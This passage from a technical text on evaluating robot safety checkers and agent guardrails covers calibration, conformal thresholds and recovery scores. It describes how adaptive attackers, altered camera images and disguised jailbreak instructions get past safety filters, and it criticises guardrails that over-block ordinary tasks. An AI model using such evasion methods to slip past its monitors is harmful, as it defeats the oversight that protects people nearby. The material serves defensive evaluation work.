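The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

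$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, but they measure different things. A forecaster that gives every run the average success rate has almost no calibration error and is useless for deciding which run to stop. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) included such a forecaster in a comparison of four methods on simulated robot-arm tasks. It had the lowest ECE, at 0.017. Its AUC for failures (the chance that a failed run gets a lower confidence than a successful one) was 0.500, the same as guessing. The paper's own method had a worse ECE of 0.062 but a better AUC of 0.876, and its Brier score was 0.068, compared with 0.094 for the forecaster.

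For ranges, the equivalent measure is coverage, the share of cases in which the real value $y_i$ fell between the predicted limits $l_i$ and $u_i$:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,l_i\le y_i\le u_i\,]$$

A 95% range should cover the real value about 95% of the time. A model can achieve this by predicting that every worker will be between 0 and 50 m away, so the evaluator should also report the average width of the ranges. Counting real values that fall above and below the range separately also helps, as with prediction errors.

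ECE can also be above zero by chance, even for a perfectly calibrated policy. With 500 trials in 12 bins, each bin holds about 42 trials. If such a policy succeeds about 90% of the time in every bin, its ECE will average about 3.7 percentage points unless the calculation corrects for chance. Small differences in ECE between two models may therefore be due to chance.

### Calibration by hazard

In the following invented example, a model predicts a 2% risk of harm in each of 1,000 cases.

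| Cases | Number | Predicted risk | Ended in harm | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 950 | 2% | 19 | 2% | 0 points |
| Near people | 50 | 2% | 10 | 20% | 18 points |
| All | 1,000 | 2% | 29 | 2.9% | 0.9 points |

All the predictions are the same, so they fall into one bin and the ECE is 0.9 points. Near people, the real risk is ten times the predicted risk. There are only 50 such cases, but chance can't explain the gap, since the 95% interval for the observed rate runs from about 11% to 33%.

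The overall gap could even be zero. If only 10 of the routine cases had ended in harm, the total would have been 20 in 1,000, as predicted, because the overestimated risk in routine cases would have cancelled out the underestimated risk near people.

The Brier score doesn't help much either. It is 0.0282 for this model and 0.0266 for a better one that predicts 2% in routine cases and 20% near people, so a reader who saw only the scores would probably think the models were about equally good.

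Wang and colleagues recommend reporting calibration separately by hazard, by how far ahead the model is predicting and by predicted severity. The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the results, because with enough groups, some will show a large gap by chance. Coverage should also be reported by group. Ranges that cover 925 of 950 routine cases and 25 of 50 cases near people have 95% coverage overall but miss half the cases near people.

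### How well calibrated robot policies are

Most published calibration results on robots concern confidence that the task will succeed. Zollo and Zemel tested four vision-language-action models in simulation, running 500 trials for each of 22 combinations of model and task set. These models choose each action from a list of discrete options and give every option a probability. They used the average probability of the chosen options as the model's confidence in success.

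In all six combinations where Zollo and Zemel tracked one of the models, OpenVLA, over time, the calibration of that confidence improved sharply until about 50% completion, then levelled off or got worse. They suggest that a policy can still have high confidence in its next movement after knocking over a bottle. A robot can't use this pattern directly, because they measured progress as a share of each trial's final length, which is unknown until the trial ends.

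They also found that averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction cut OpenVLA's ECE by up to about 40%, while the robot still acted on the original wording. *CalVLA* (2026) instead uses the outcomes of past attempts to train the policy itself, so that its action probabilities separate successes from failures.

Results on physical robots are more limited. Huang and colleagues estimated confidence from how closely the policy's internal states resembled those in successful demonstrations, and tested this method in 151 runs of a real arm. The table compares the method's Brier scores with those of a constant forecast equal to each task's success rate $p$, which scores $p(1-p)$.

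| Task | Successes | Brier score, *VLAConf* | Brier score, constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Duck into cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Folding a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant forecast did slightly better on every task. The comparison is a little unfair, because the constant forecast uses a success rate that nobody knew beforehand. Still, these scores don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the confidence signal "remains informative" on physical runs.

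None of this measures confidence in safety, so the warehouse evaluators have to test the predicted chance of a violation against recorded violations.

### Why conformal guarantees can fail

Conformal calibration sets a threshold or the width of a range so that errors stay below a chosen rate. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) applies it to a safety filter for a simulated ball in a maze. The filter uses the world model's compressed, or latent, description of the scene to give every planned action a danger score. If the score is at or above a threshold, the filter blocks the action and the ball brakes instead.

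To set the threshold, they took 598 hazardous actions that they had not used in training and chose the 11th-lowest danger score among them. Suppose a new hazardous action comes from the same source as those 598. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is 11/599, or 1.8%. In general, with $n$ calibration hazards and a target rate $\delta$, the threshold $\tau$ is the $k$-th lowest score, where $k=\lfloor\delta(n+1)\rfloor$, and

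$$P(\text{score}<\tau \mid \text{hazard})\le\frac{k}{n+1}\le\delta$$

The attraction is that this holds however bad the scores are. A poor filter just has to refuse more safe actions to achieve it.

The argument depends on the new case being exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that reordering them all would not change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but cases selected because of their scores, or because of something related to their scores, generally don't.

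A planner selects cases in this way through model exploitation, its tendency to pick plans the model is too optimistic about. Suppose the model badly overestimates the distance to a person on 5% of routes. A route picked at random then has a 95% chance of avoiding this error. But if the planner compares 20 routes and the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one route has it. In the worst case, the planner picks such a route whenever there is one, and coverage falls from 95% to 36%. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filter on random actions and left extending it to a planner's proposals for future work.

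*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) partly addresses this problem by planning with conformal error sets around the world model's predictions and keeping the planner inside the region that the calibration data covers. The guarantee still assumes that errors during operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors. The paper supports this assumption by collecting calibration data from runs with varied starts and goals.

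An attacker is a worse problem because they look for the hazards a filter misses. If the filter misses 1.8% of hazards in the ordinary mix, an attacker who can find and recreate those hazards will get past it every time. Calibrating on attacked images would help only against attacks that choose their images in the same way. *When World Models Lie* notes that the filter's own interventions can also break exchangeability if the calibration data contains no recovery actions.

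Even when the guarantee holds, it covers one decision at a time. About a sixth of the logged actions in the maze were hazards, so an episode of 60 actions would contain about ten. If the filter has an independent 2% chance of accepting each hazard, it has an 18% chance of accepting at least one during the episode.

### What tests of latent safety filters found

The maze experiment also shows how much the selection of cases matters without an attack. The maze contains a block that appears in the camera image but not in the ball's position and speed readings. Mootz and colleagues compared three filters, all with a target of 2%. One used the world model's ordinary latent description, one used a description also trained to predict safety, and one used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

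| Input to the filter | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world-model description | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% |
| Description also trained on safety | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% |

All three filters met the target, within chance variation, across the full mix of hazards, most of which evidently involved walls. But the filter that used the ordinary description accepted hazards caused by the block at more than seven times its target rate.

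The last column comes from 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block is, so that the same action is safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the ordinary description gave both scenes in every pair the same verdict. In 116 pairs (19%), it accepted both and so approved the hazardous action. The world model had learned to predict the ball well without keeping track of the block, and no choice of threshold can recover that missing information. These results come from one simulated environment and one world model, so the gaps may differ in size for other robots.

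A filter can also be confidently wrong when conditions have changed since training. In *When World Models Lie*, a simulated car enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. One existing filter measures disagreement among several predictors, but their predictions continued to agree until the car crashed. Another checks whether its safety estimates are consistent over time, but those estimates were consistent with the same wrong model.

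The paper's own filter measures how far the latest prediction was from the state that the camera then showed. It allows for errors up to a certain radius and assumes the worst case within it. After each step it adjusts the rate $\alpha_t$ that sets the radius:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius (a miss) and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target share of misses, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly $\alpha_t$ adjusts. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the radius. With the paper's settings ($\alpha=0.2$, $\lambda=0.05$), the share of misses over $T$ steps is within $17/T$ of 20%, so it is within 5 percentage points after 340 steps.

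This holds for any sequence of errors, including one that an attacker chose, but it does not fully solve the problem of selected cases, for three reasons. First, the guarantee is an average over time, so if the robot spends 10% of its time near people, all of that time could fall within the permitted 20%. Second, the observed state comes from the camera, so an attacker who alters the images can make a wrong prediction look right. Third, the paper caps the radius because an unlimited one would make the filter far too cautious, and the guarantee for the capped version again requires exchangeable runs. With the settings for the physical robot, the capped version guarantees only that, in at least 75% of runs, the error exceeds the radius in at most 45% of steps, plus the $17/T$ term.

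The experimental results are better than that bound suggests. The researchers compared four filters in 480 runs of a task in which a real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received outdated camera images, the paper's filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the next best filter. This is good evidence for monitoring prediction errors when the fault is a delay or a change in the physics. The experiments did not include an attacker trying to hide the error.

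### The checker's verdicts in the warehouse test

In the warehouse test, an example with invented figures, the safety checker recorded its verdicts on the 800 undefended runs without intervening. A run is unsafe if the robot violates the 0.5 m rule. A run counts as flagged if the checker would have blocked at least one action before any violation, and as approved otherwise.

| | Approved, safe | Approved, unsafe | Flagged, safe | Flagged, unsafe | Total |
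|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 361 | 4 | 19 | 16 | 400 |
| Attacked | 240 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 400 |

These verdicts also provide a check on calibration. Suppose the model had predicted a 1% chance of a violation for every run that the checker approved. We would then expect 3.65 violations among the approved clean runs, and there were 4. Among the 270 approved runs under attack, we would expect 2.7, and there were 30. That many violations prove the 1% forecast wrong under attack, although a single one would not, since 1% events do sometimes happen.

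Liu and colleagues call for measuring a "predicted-safe-but-actually-unsafe" rate but don't fix its denominator. Two different rates fit the name.

| Rate | Clean | Attacked | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of approvals | 4/365 = 1.1% | 30/270 = 11.1% | If the checker approves a run, how likely is the run to be unsafe? |
| Miss rate | 4/20 = 20% | 30/100 = 30% | What share of the unsafe runs does the checker let through? |

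A developer could truthfully publish 11.1% and a critic 30% for the same checker under the same attack. An operator deciding whether to rely on an approval needs the unsafe share of approvals. The miss rate, which the conformal bound in the maze experiment limits, is better for comparing checkers. Neither measure is enough alone, because a checker that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero.

The unsafe share of approvals depends heavily on how common hazards are. If $h$ is the share of runs that are unsafe, $m$ is the miss rate and $a$ is the share of safe runs that the checker approves, then

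$$\text{unsafe share of approvals}=\frac{hm}{hm+(1-h)\,a}$$

Under attack, $m$ is 0.3 and $a$ is 0.8. The next table keeps those two values fixed and changes only the frequency of hazards.

| Share of runs that are unsafe | Unsafe share of approvals |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 1.9% |
| 25% (the attacked runs) | 11.1% |
| 50% | 27.3% |

A vendor could therefore make any checker look good by testing it in quiet aisles. If 1% of runs are unsafe, a checker that approves everything has an unsafe share of only 1%.

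The formula also helps explain the rise from 1.1% to 11.1%. If hazards were as frequent as they were under attack, but the checker performed as it did on clean runs ($m=0.2$, $a=0.95$), the unsafe share would be 6.6%. More than half of the rise therefore comes from the attack making violations more common, and the rest from the checker doing worse. Whether the checker got worse at catching violations is uncertain, because the clean miss rate is based on only 20 unsafe runs and its 95% interval is about 8% to 42%.

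Some checkers inspect the predicted future rather than the command the robot is about to carry out. Li, Yang and Wang (2026) found in *BadWAM* that a plausible predicted future does not guarantee a matching action, which is one reason to log the command sent.

### Detectors that warn too late

Researchers have also built failure detectors, which monitor a robot and raise an alarm when a run seems to be going wrong. Huang and colleagues describe two. SAFE learns from labelled successes and failures, using the internal features of a vision-language-action model, while FAIL-Detect compares detectors that learn only from successful runs. Training only on successes avoids collecting dangerous failures, but the detector may then raise an alarm at anything unfamiliar.

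Studies often rank detectors by AUC, which ignores how often failures occur and when the alarm sounds. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the share of alarms that were real and the share of failures caught, at the alarm threshold and failure rate found in actual use. They also recommend measuring the delay from the start of the hazard to the first alarm that somebody can act on. A robot moving at 1.2 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 1.2 seconds to stop. It can avoid a collision if the alarm comes two seconds ahead but not if it comes half a second ahead, yet the detector could get the same AUC in both cases.

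These tests can depend on hindsight. In 300 simulated runs, Huang and colleagues used low confidence to decide when an expert policy should briefly take over. Help in 10% of the runs raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%, while help in a randomly chosen 9% raised it to 89.7%. But the method chose runs by their highest risk score over the whole run, which a working robot couldn't do, and Huang and colleagues describe this as a retrospective analysis. When the method called the expert in 30% of runs, the success rate was 92.0%, below the 94.0% achieved by calling the expert at a fixed time in 27.3% of runs.

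### Outcomes that an active checker hides

The warehouse evaluators could fill in the table of verdicts only because the checker did not intervene. If it had stopped the robot in all 130 flagged attacked runs, they would have seen 30 violations among the 270 approved runs but would not know how the flagged runs would have ended. They could still have calculated the unsafe share of approvals, but the miss rate could have been anything from 19%, if all the flagged runs would have ended in a violation, to 100%, if none would have.

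It is tempting to count all 130 stops as accidents prevented. In the invented test, 60 of those runs would have been safe anyway.

The simplest solution is silent logging, as in the warehouse test, where the checker records its verdicts without affecting the robot. This gives an outcome for every run. It also lets every violation happen, so it suits simulators and test areas with dummies, but is hard to justify around people unless something else protects them. If an emergency stop does so, it will again hide some of the outcomes. Silent logging also tests the checker only in situations the robot reaches without it, which may differ from those it faces after the checker has stopped it, for example in the middle of an aisle.

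In simulator replay, the checker can block actions during the test, and the evaluator later runs the blocked actions in the simulator to see what would have happened. Whether an action counts as hazardous depends on what the robot is assumed to do next. Mootz and colleagues count an action as hazardous if the ball touches something during the action or while braking afterwards. By their definition, an action that leaves just enough room to brake is safe, even if carrying on would have caused a crash. The evaluator has to choose such a rule before the test, and the accuracy of the results also depends on how well the simulator models how people would have moved.

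*When World Models Lie* used a similar method with a real arm in its tomato experiment. The researchers recorded successful and failed throws, then replayed the same actions with each filter switched on. They knew how each throw had ended without a filter, so they could count the failures a filter rescued and the successes it spoiled. However, a fixed recording doesn't respond to what the filter does. One competing filter often made the robot stall in closed-loop simulation, and the paper notes that this did not happen in the replays.

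The third possibility is randomised checks, in which the checker works normally but lets a randomly chosen share of flagged runs continue. Suppose the evaluators let 26 of the 130 flagged attacked runs (20%) continue, and 14 of them end in a violation. Dividing 14 by 0.2 gives an estimate of 70 unsafe runs among those flagged, and a miss rate of 30/(30+70), or 30%. With so few runs, chance could easily have produced 10 or 18 violations, which would have changed the estimated miss rate to 37.5% or 25%.

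Randomising avoids relying on a simulator, but it works only if every kind of flagged run has some chance of going ahead. If the evaluators always stop the runs that look most dangerous, the estimate doesn't cover those runs. Wang and colleagues similarly accept estimates of outcomes from logged data only with explicit assumptions about what the data covers. Letting a robot continue towards a real person after its checker has raised an alarm would be indefensible, so on a physical robot this method needs dummies and low speeds. Those conditions may change how often the checker is right.

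## Measuring what a defence restores and costs

So far, the warehouse robot's safety checker has only recorded its verdicts. To evaluate it as a defence, the evaluators put its verdicts into effect and repeat the 400 situations with and without an attack. They then run the same situations under an adaptive attack, whose designer knows about the checker. All the results are invented.

| 400 runs each | Boxes delivered | Runs with a violation |
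|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 368 | 20 |
| Clean, checker active | 340 | 6 |
| Attacked, no defence | 240 | 100 |
| Attacked, checker active | 272 | 36 |
| Adaptive attack, checker active | 248 | 72 |

### The recovery score

ARB4WM also measures how much of an attack's damage a defence undoes. Its recovery score divides the performance that the defence wins back by the performance that the attack took away:

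$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{defended}-\text{attacked}}{\text{clean}-\text{attacked}}=\frac{272-240}{368-240}=0.25$$

A score of 0 means the defence didn't help, and 1 means it restored clean performance. A negative score means the robot did worse with the defence than without it. The checker recovered a quarter of the lost deliveries, but that estimate is rough. With 400 runs in each condition, its 95% interval is about 0.04 to 0.46 if we treat the defended and undefended runs as independent.

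"Clean" in this formula means without an attack and without the defence, so the score doesn't show how much the defence lowers the success rate when there is no attack. The evaluators have to report that separately. Here the success rate without an attack fell by 7 percentage points, from 92% to 85%, when the defence was added. This loss also limits the recovery the checker can reach. Even if the attack had no effect on the defended robot, the robot would deliver 340 boxes, for a score of $(340-240)/128=0.78$.

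The checker loses 28 deliveries in every 400 clean runs and gains 32 in every 400 attacked runs. It therefore increases total deliveries only if the attacker is active in more than 47% of runs, so deliveries alone are a poor reason to install it.

The case for the checker is that it reduces violations, which the recovery score leaves out. The attack added 80 runs with a violation and the checker removed 64, so the same formula gives a recovery of 0.80 for violations. Both scores are needed, because a reader who saw only the 0.25 for deliveries would think that the checker had mostly failed, and the 0.80 does not show that most of the lost deliveries stayed lost.

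### When the attack did little damage

The recovery score divides by the damage the attack does, so it is unstable when that damage is small. Suppose a weak attack lowers deliveries from 368 to 364, and the defended robot makes 340 both under attack and in clean runs. Recovery is then $(340-364)/(368-364)=-6$, which reflects only the deliveries that the defence loses even without an attack. With a success rate of 92%, chance alone typically changes the count by about five deliveries from one set of 400 runs to the next, so the denominator could as easily have been 1, or zero, which would leave the score undefined.

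Averages over many conditions can have the same problem. Suppose an attack lowers performance on one task from 100 to 20 and the defence raises it to 60, a recovery of 0.5. On a second task, the attack lowers performance from 100 to 98 and the defence lowers it further to 90, a recovery of −4. The average recovery is −1.75, although the defence gained 40 points on the first task and lost only 8 on the second. Dividing the total net gain by the total damage from the attacks gives $32/82=0.39$, a fairer summary.

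ARB4WM's mean recovery averages individual ratios across tasks and perturbation budgets, including small budgets that often do little damage. Anyone using the score should choose a minimum damage threshold before the test and report cases below it as plain differences instead of ratios.

### The adaptive gap

The adaptive gap is the recovery against an ordinary attack minus the recovery against an adaptive one. The warehouse robot delivered 248 boxes under the adaptive attack, so recovery fell to $8/128$, or about 0.06. The gap is therefore about 0.19.

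That gap comes from 24 lost deliveries, which could still be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise in violations, which doubled from 36 to 72. Recovery measured in violations fell from 0.80 to 0.35.

Zhang and colleagues measured both quantities in ARB4WM for three simple ways of cleaning up a camera image. JPEG compression removes fine detail, median filtering replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and the third method adds random noise meant to mask the attacker's changes. They tested these on eight tasks, first with attacks designed against the unprotected agent and then with attacks designed to account for the preprocessing.

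Compression and median filtering recovered the most against the ordinary attacks. They remove much of the fine pattern that the attack adds and keep the coarse shapes that the agent needs. Noise did worse because it damages useful pixels as readily as altered ones, and its recovery was sometimes negative. Compression and filtering helped considerably less against the adaptive attacks, because both apply a fixed transformation to the image and an attacker can predict what will survive it.

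Noise had the smallest adaptive gap of the three defences because it had little benefit to lose, not because it was the most dependable. Suppose one defence recovers 0.60 against ordinary attacks and 0.30 against adaptive ones, while another recovers 0.05 and 0.04. The gaps are 0.30 and 0.01, but the first defence is still more than seven times as useful against an attacker who knows about it. Adaptive recovery is therefore the number to compare, since the gap mainly measures how much the ordinary test overstated a defence's benefit.

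A small gap can also come from a weak adaptive attack. An attacker who knows about the defence can always use the ordinary attack instead. If the gap is negative by more than chance explains, the evaluators searched poorly for an adaptive attack.

Recovery also varied a good deal between tasks. It was highest for sliding a plate back with a simulated arm and lowest for balancing a pole on a cart. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the plate, table and goal remain recognisable after compression, whereas smoothing blurs the thin pole, whose angle the agent must judge precisely. If they are right, the warehouse evaluators should worry about small or distant people, who may occupy only a few pixels.

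The effect of preprocessing also depended on the agent. On the four tasks used to compare agents, it worsened Dreamer-Pro's performance under attack. A defence tested on one world model therefore needs retesting before it is used with another.

### False blocks

A false block is an intervention against something that would have been safe. In its silent verdicts, the checker flagged 60 of the 300 attacked runs that stayed safe (20%) and 19 of the 380 clean runs that stayed safe (5%).

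These rates use safe runs as the denominator. Someone who has to respond to each alarm would care more about the share of flagged runs that were safe, which is 46% under attack (60 of 130) and 54% in clean runs (19 of 35). So more than half of the flagged clean runs needed no intervention, even though the false-block rate is only 5%.

The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per run or per decision. *DreamGuard* (2026), which tests a guardrail for software agents, counts a safe run as a false positive if the guardrail intervenes at any point in it. Counting individual decisions is also correct but gives a much lower rate, which a developer will be tempted to report. For example, if a warehouse run has 60 decisions and false blocks occur independently, a rate of 5% per run corresponds to less than 0.1% per decision.

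A false block may cause anything from a short detour to a failed delivery, so the evaluators should also record what happened after each one. Correct blocks can also prevent deliveries. With the checker active, the robot delivered 28 fewer boxes in clean runs, although only 19 of the silent verdicts had been false alarms.

Some false blocks are unavoidable given the information available to a filter. Mootz and colleagues, who compared safety filters for a ball in a maze, propose a way to estimate how many. They group recorded actions into cells, each holding similar actions taken in situations that the world model represents as similar. A filter that gives one verdict per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse every action in a cell that contains a hazard, including the safe ones. They call the share of safe actions that fall in these mixed cells the overlap, and prove that it is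 the lowest rate at which such a filter can refuse safe actions.

Suppose the record contains 1,000 safe actions and 120 of them share a cell with a hazard, an overlap of 12%. Adjusting the threshold can't bring refusals of safe actions below 12% without letting a hazard through, so the remedy is a representation that separates safe situations from hazardous ones. In the maze, the filter with its own safety encoder had the lowest overlap of the three designs. At the same limit on missed hazards, it also refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals.

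But the overlap depends on the size of the cells. If the cells are very small, no two recorded actions share one and the overlap is zero, whatever information the filter receives. The proof also doesn't cover a trained classifier that can give different outputs within a cell, the kind of filter Mootz and colleagues use. The overlap is better for comparing representations at one fixed cell size than for predicting how many false blocks a deployed filter will cause.

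### The robot that always stops

Every test of a defence should include, for comparison, a robot that never moves. In the warehouse it would have no violations in 800 runs, provided that nobody walked up to it. Its recovery measured in violations would be $100/80=1.25$, where 1 is full recovery. But it would deliver nothing, so its ordinary recovery score would be $(0-240)/128$, or about −1.9. Wang and colleagues warn about this case in their October 2026 survey and recommend reporting completion time, interventions and the smallest safety margin alongside violations.

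A slightly more sophisticated baseline refuses jobs at random. If the robot refused 64% of its jobs under attack, violations would fall from 100 to 36, the same as with the checker, but deliveries would fall to about 86. The table shows this comparison for each condition, again with invented figures.

| Condition | Runs with a violation | Delivered with the checker | Delivered with random refusal |
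|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 340 | 110 |
| Attacked | 36 | 272 | 86 |
| Adaptive attack | 72 | 248 | 173 |

The checker clearly does more than keep the robot idle. Its advantage over refusing jobs at random is smallest against the adaptive attack, where randomly refusing 28% of jobs would have prevented as many violations as the checker did.

Standing still isn't always safe, because a robot that stops in a forklift's path creates a new hazard. Mootz and colleagues' guarantee for their filter therefore assumes a backup action, such as braking, that keeps the system in a state from which it can stay safe. An evaluator has to test the backup action as well as the decision to use it.

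### What guardrail studies report

*RoboSafe* (2025) shows why protection and ordinary performance belong in one table. It is a guardrail for household agents that plan with a vision-language model, and it uses a second such model rather than a learned world model. Before each action, it compares the scene with stored examples of hazards and writes short conditions that a program can check, such as that there is no fork in the microwave. It blocks the action if a condition is broken. It also reviews recent steps and inserts a missing one, such as turning off the stove.

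*RoboSafe* tested a guardrail on three simulated agents, using hazardous and ordinary instructions. The guardrail refused 89.89% of the hazardous instructions for the right reason, and the agents carried out 4.78% of them, compared with 84.11% without it. On longer tasks where the order of steps matters, the agents produced a safe plan in 36.67% of cases, up from 10% without the guardrail, and executed one in 32.00%, up from 8%.

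The next table adds ordinary tasks and four other defences. ThinkSafe uses a model to judge each action, AgentSpec enforces hand-written rules, Poex adds safety instructions to the agent's prompt, and GuardAgent was designed for software agents. The first two columns of results are averages over the three agents, in per cent. The last column, calculated from them, gives the share of hazardous tasks that would remain if a guardrail refused at random and lost the same share of ordinary tasks as the defence in that row.

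| Guardrail | Hazardous tasks carried out | Ordinary tasks completed | Hazardous tasks left by random refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 96.2 | – |
| AgentSpec | 66.2 | 91.2 | 79.7 |
| Poex | 74.9 | 39.1 | 34.2 |
| GuardAgent | 54.2 | 53.9 | 47.1 |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6 | 24.1 | 21.1 |
| *RoboSafe* | 4.8 | 89.0 | 77.8 |

ThinkSafe did almost as well as *RoboSafe* on hazardous tasks, but it let the agents complete only 24.1% of their ordinary tasks. Much of its safety therefore came from blocking tasks. Poex and GuardAgent did worse than random refusal. *RoboSafe* lowered ordinary performance by about 7 percentage points and reduced harm by far more.

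The developers produced these results themselves, and they drew *RoboSafe*'s starting examples from the same benchmark as the test tasks. They also tried a role-playing attack that tricks agents into harmful actions, and with *RoboSafe* running, the agents carried out 5.22% of the hazardous tasks. That attack was not designed to get past *RoboSafe*, so the figure is little evidence of its adaptive recovery.

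*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful independent check on such claims by comparing six guardrails on the same simulated household agents. It used 300 unsafe instructions, disguised by five attack methods, and 300 safe ones, and measured protection, false positives, completed tasks and added time. No guardrail was best on all four measures.

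With GPT-4o as the planner and no guardrail, 47.7% of the attacked instructions ended in the intended harm. EMBGuard, a classifier trained for this purpose, reduced the rate to 19.7% when it read only the instruction, but only to 32.4% when it also received the camera image, perhaps because the image led it to give less weight to warning signs in the text. Fixed rules added almost no time, trained classifiers added a modest amount, and guardrails that consulted a language model added the most.

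Evaluators should count a defence's interventions separately from harm, because subtracting harm rates alone can overstate how much harm the interventions prevented. RoboGuard, which checks finished plans against safety rules, intervened in only 18% of attacked episodes, yet harm fell from 47.7% to 23.9%. Those interventions could have lowered the harm rate by at most 18 percentage points, to about 30%. The rest of the fall must have another cause, such as variation in the agent's plans between runs or an effect of the guardrail that the intervention count misses.

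### Three delays

Wang and colleagues' survey describes three intervals that reports often combine under "latency", including the delay before the first useful alarm. The last column applies them to an invented incident with the robot moving at 1.5 m/s.

| Interval | Starts when | Ends when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | The hazard begins, according to a source other than the detector | The first alert that the system or a person can act on appears | 300 ms |
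| Intervention delay | That alert appears | The brake, backup controller or human takeover takes effect | 40 ms |
| Recovery time | The robot enters an unsafe or degraded mode | It is back in a safe state and its normal mode | 15 s |

At 1.5 m/s, a robot travels 6 cm during a 40 ms intervention delay. It travels another 45 cm during the detection delay and 1.13 m while braking at 1 m/s², for a total of about 1.64 m after the hazard begins. Halving the intervention delay would save 3 cm, while halving the detection delay would save more than 22 cm. A vendor who advertises a 40 ms response may be referring only to the intervention delay, which adds the least to the stopping distance.

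In this incident, the recovery time starts when the state estimate loses the worker, at the same moment as the detection delay, and lasts until the robot returns to normal driving. It overlaps the other two stages rather than following them, so adding the three numbers would count the first 340 ms twice.

The average check time doesn't show how long the slowest checks take. If a check takes 40 ms on average but 400 ms one time in a hundred, the robot travels 0.6 m during a slow check, which is more than the 0.5 m safety distance. At ten checks a second, a slow check happens about every ten seconds. Evaluators should therefore report the times of the slowest 1% of checks and of the single slowest check alongside the average.

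Average recovery time can also mislead, because some runs never recover. Suppose 80 of 100 interrupted runs resume after an average of 10 seconds and the other 20 are still stuck when the test ends. Reporting only the 10-second average leaves out those 20 runs, which are the worst cases. It is better to set a deadline in advance and report the share of interrupted runs that recovered within it.

When the checker relies on a world model, the model's errors can lengthen the detection delay. *When World Models Lie* points out that an optimistic model predicts harmless outcomes for unsafe actions, so the filter intervenes late when the danger is greatest. Measuring the delay only in situations that the model predicts well would miss this. Wang and colleagues also recommend deliberately delaying alerts, disabling the monitor and making the backup controller unavailable, to see how the robot responds.

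### Computing time and human help

The computing time a defence adds depends on what a study measures. *RoboSafe* reports 0.15 seconds per action for one agent, against 0.13 seconds without a guardrail, and calls the difference negligible. The measurement covers verification and execution of the action. A query to a large vision-language model normally takes much longer than the 0.02-second difference, so the reported time probably excludes the guardrail model's reasoning. The independent finding that guardrails of this type are the slowest also suggests this.

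*DreamGuard* measures the time between the guardrail receiving its input and returning a decision. This definition is clear but covers only one call. If the warehouse robot waits 40 ms for each of 60 checks, the delivery takes 2.4 seconds longer. The guardrail comparison instead divides the average duration of a guarded episode by that of an unguarded one. This ratio includes every call, but episodes that the guardrail cuts short lower the guarded average, so the ratio should be calculated only for completed tasks.

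A check can slow the robot down even if the robot never waits for it. If the robot plans ten times a second and the checker uses 40 ms of each 100 ms on the same processor, the planner has only 60 ms left, so it may compare fewer routes and choose a slower one. Tests on a large server would not show this, so evaluators should run the defended robot on the hardware it will carry.

A defence may also take up human operators' time. If a remote operator had to take over in 40 of the 272 deliveries made under attack with the checker active, the robot completed only 232 by itself. That is fewer than the 240 it completed with no defence, so recovery for unaided deliveries would be −0.06 instead of 0.25. Evaluators should log when each takeover began, how long it lasted and whether it was necessary. At three minutes each, 40 takeovers take two hours of an operator's time, and if several robots need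 help at once, some will have to wait.

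## Combining the measurements into a verdict

With its safety checker active, the invented warehouse robot has 14 fewer runs with a violation in 400 clean runs, and it makes 28 fewer deliveries. Whether that makes it a better robot depends on how much a violation matters compared with a delivery, which no measurement can determine. Any method of combining the results assumes an answer, so the choice of method can change which robot ranks higher.

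### Four ways to combine results

An evaluator can report safety and utility separately instead of combining them. In their October 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues recommend either doing this or showing a Pareto frontier. A system is on the frontier if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Under the original attack, the defended robot did better on both measures, with more deliveries (272 against 240) and fewer runs with a violation (36 against 100). In clean runs, both versions are on the frontier. This method works best when readers have different priorities, because each can make the trade-off for themselves. But a robot that never moves is also on the frontier, since no robot has fewer violations. A frontier also doesn't provide the single ranking that a leaderboard needs.

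Another method sets pass-fail limits on safety and compares the utility of the systems that pass. It suits cases where a law or an insurer fixes the limit, because extra deliveries can't then make up for exceeding it. However, a tiny change in the limit can reverse the result. If the limit allows violations in up to 20 clean runs, both versions of the robot pass and the undefended one wins on deliveries. If it allows only 19, only the defended one passes. The method also can't rank systems that all fail.

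A weighted sum suits outcomes that have a common price, such as delay and battery wear. For the warehouse, let the score be the success rate minus $w$ times the violation rate, both in percentage points. In clean runs the scores are

$$\text{undefended}=92-5w,\qquad \text{defended}=85-1.5w$$

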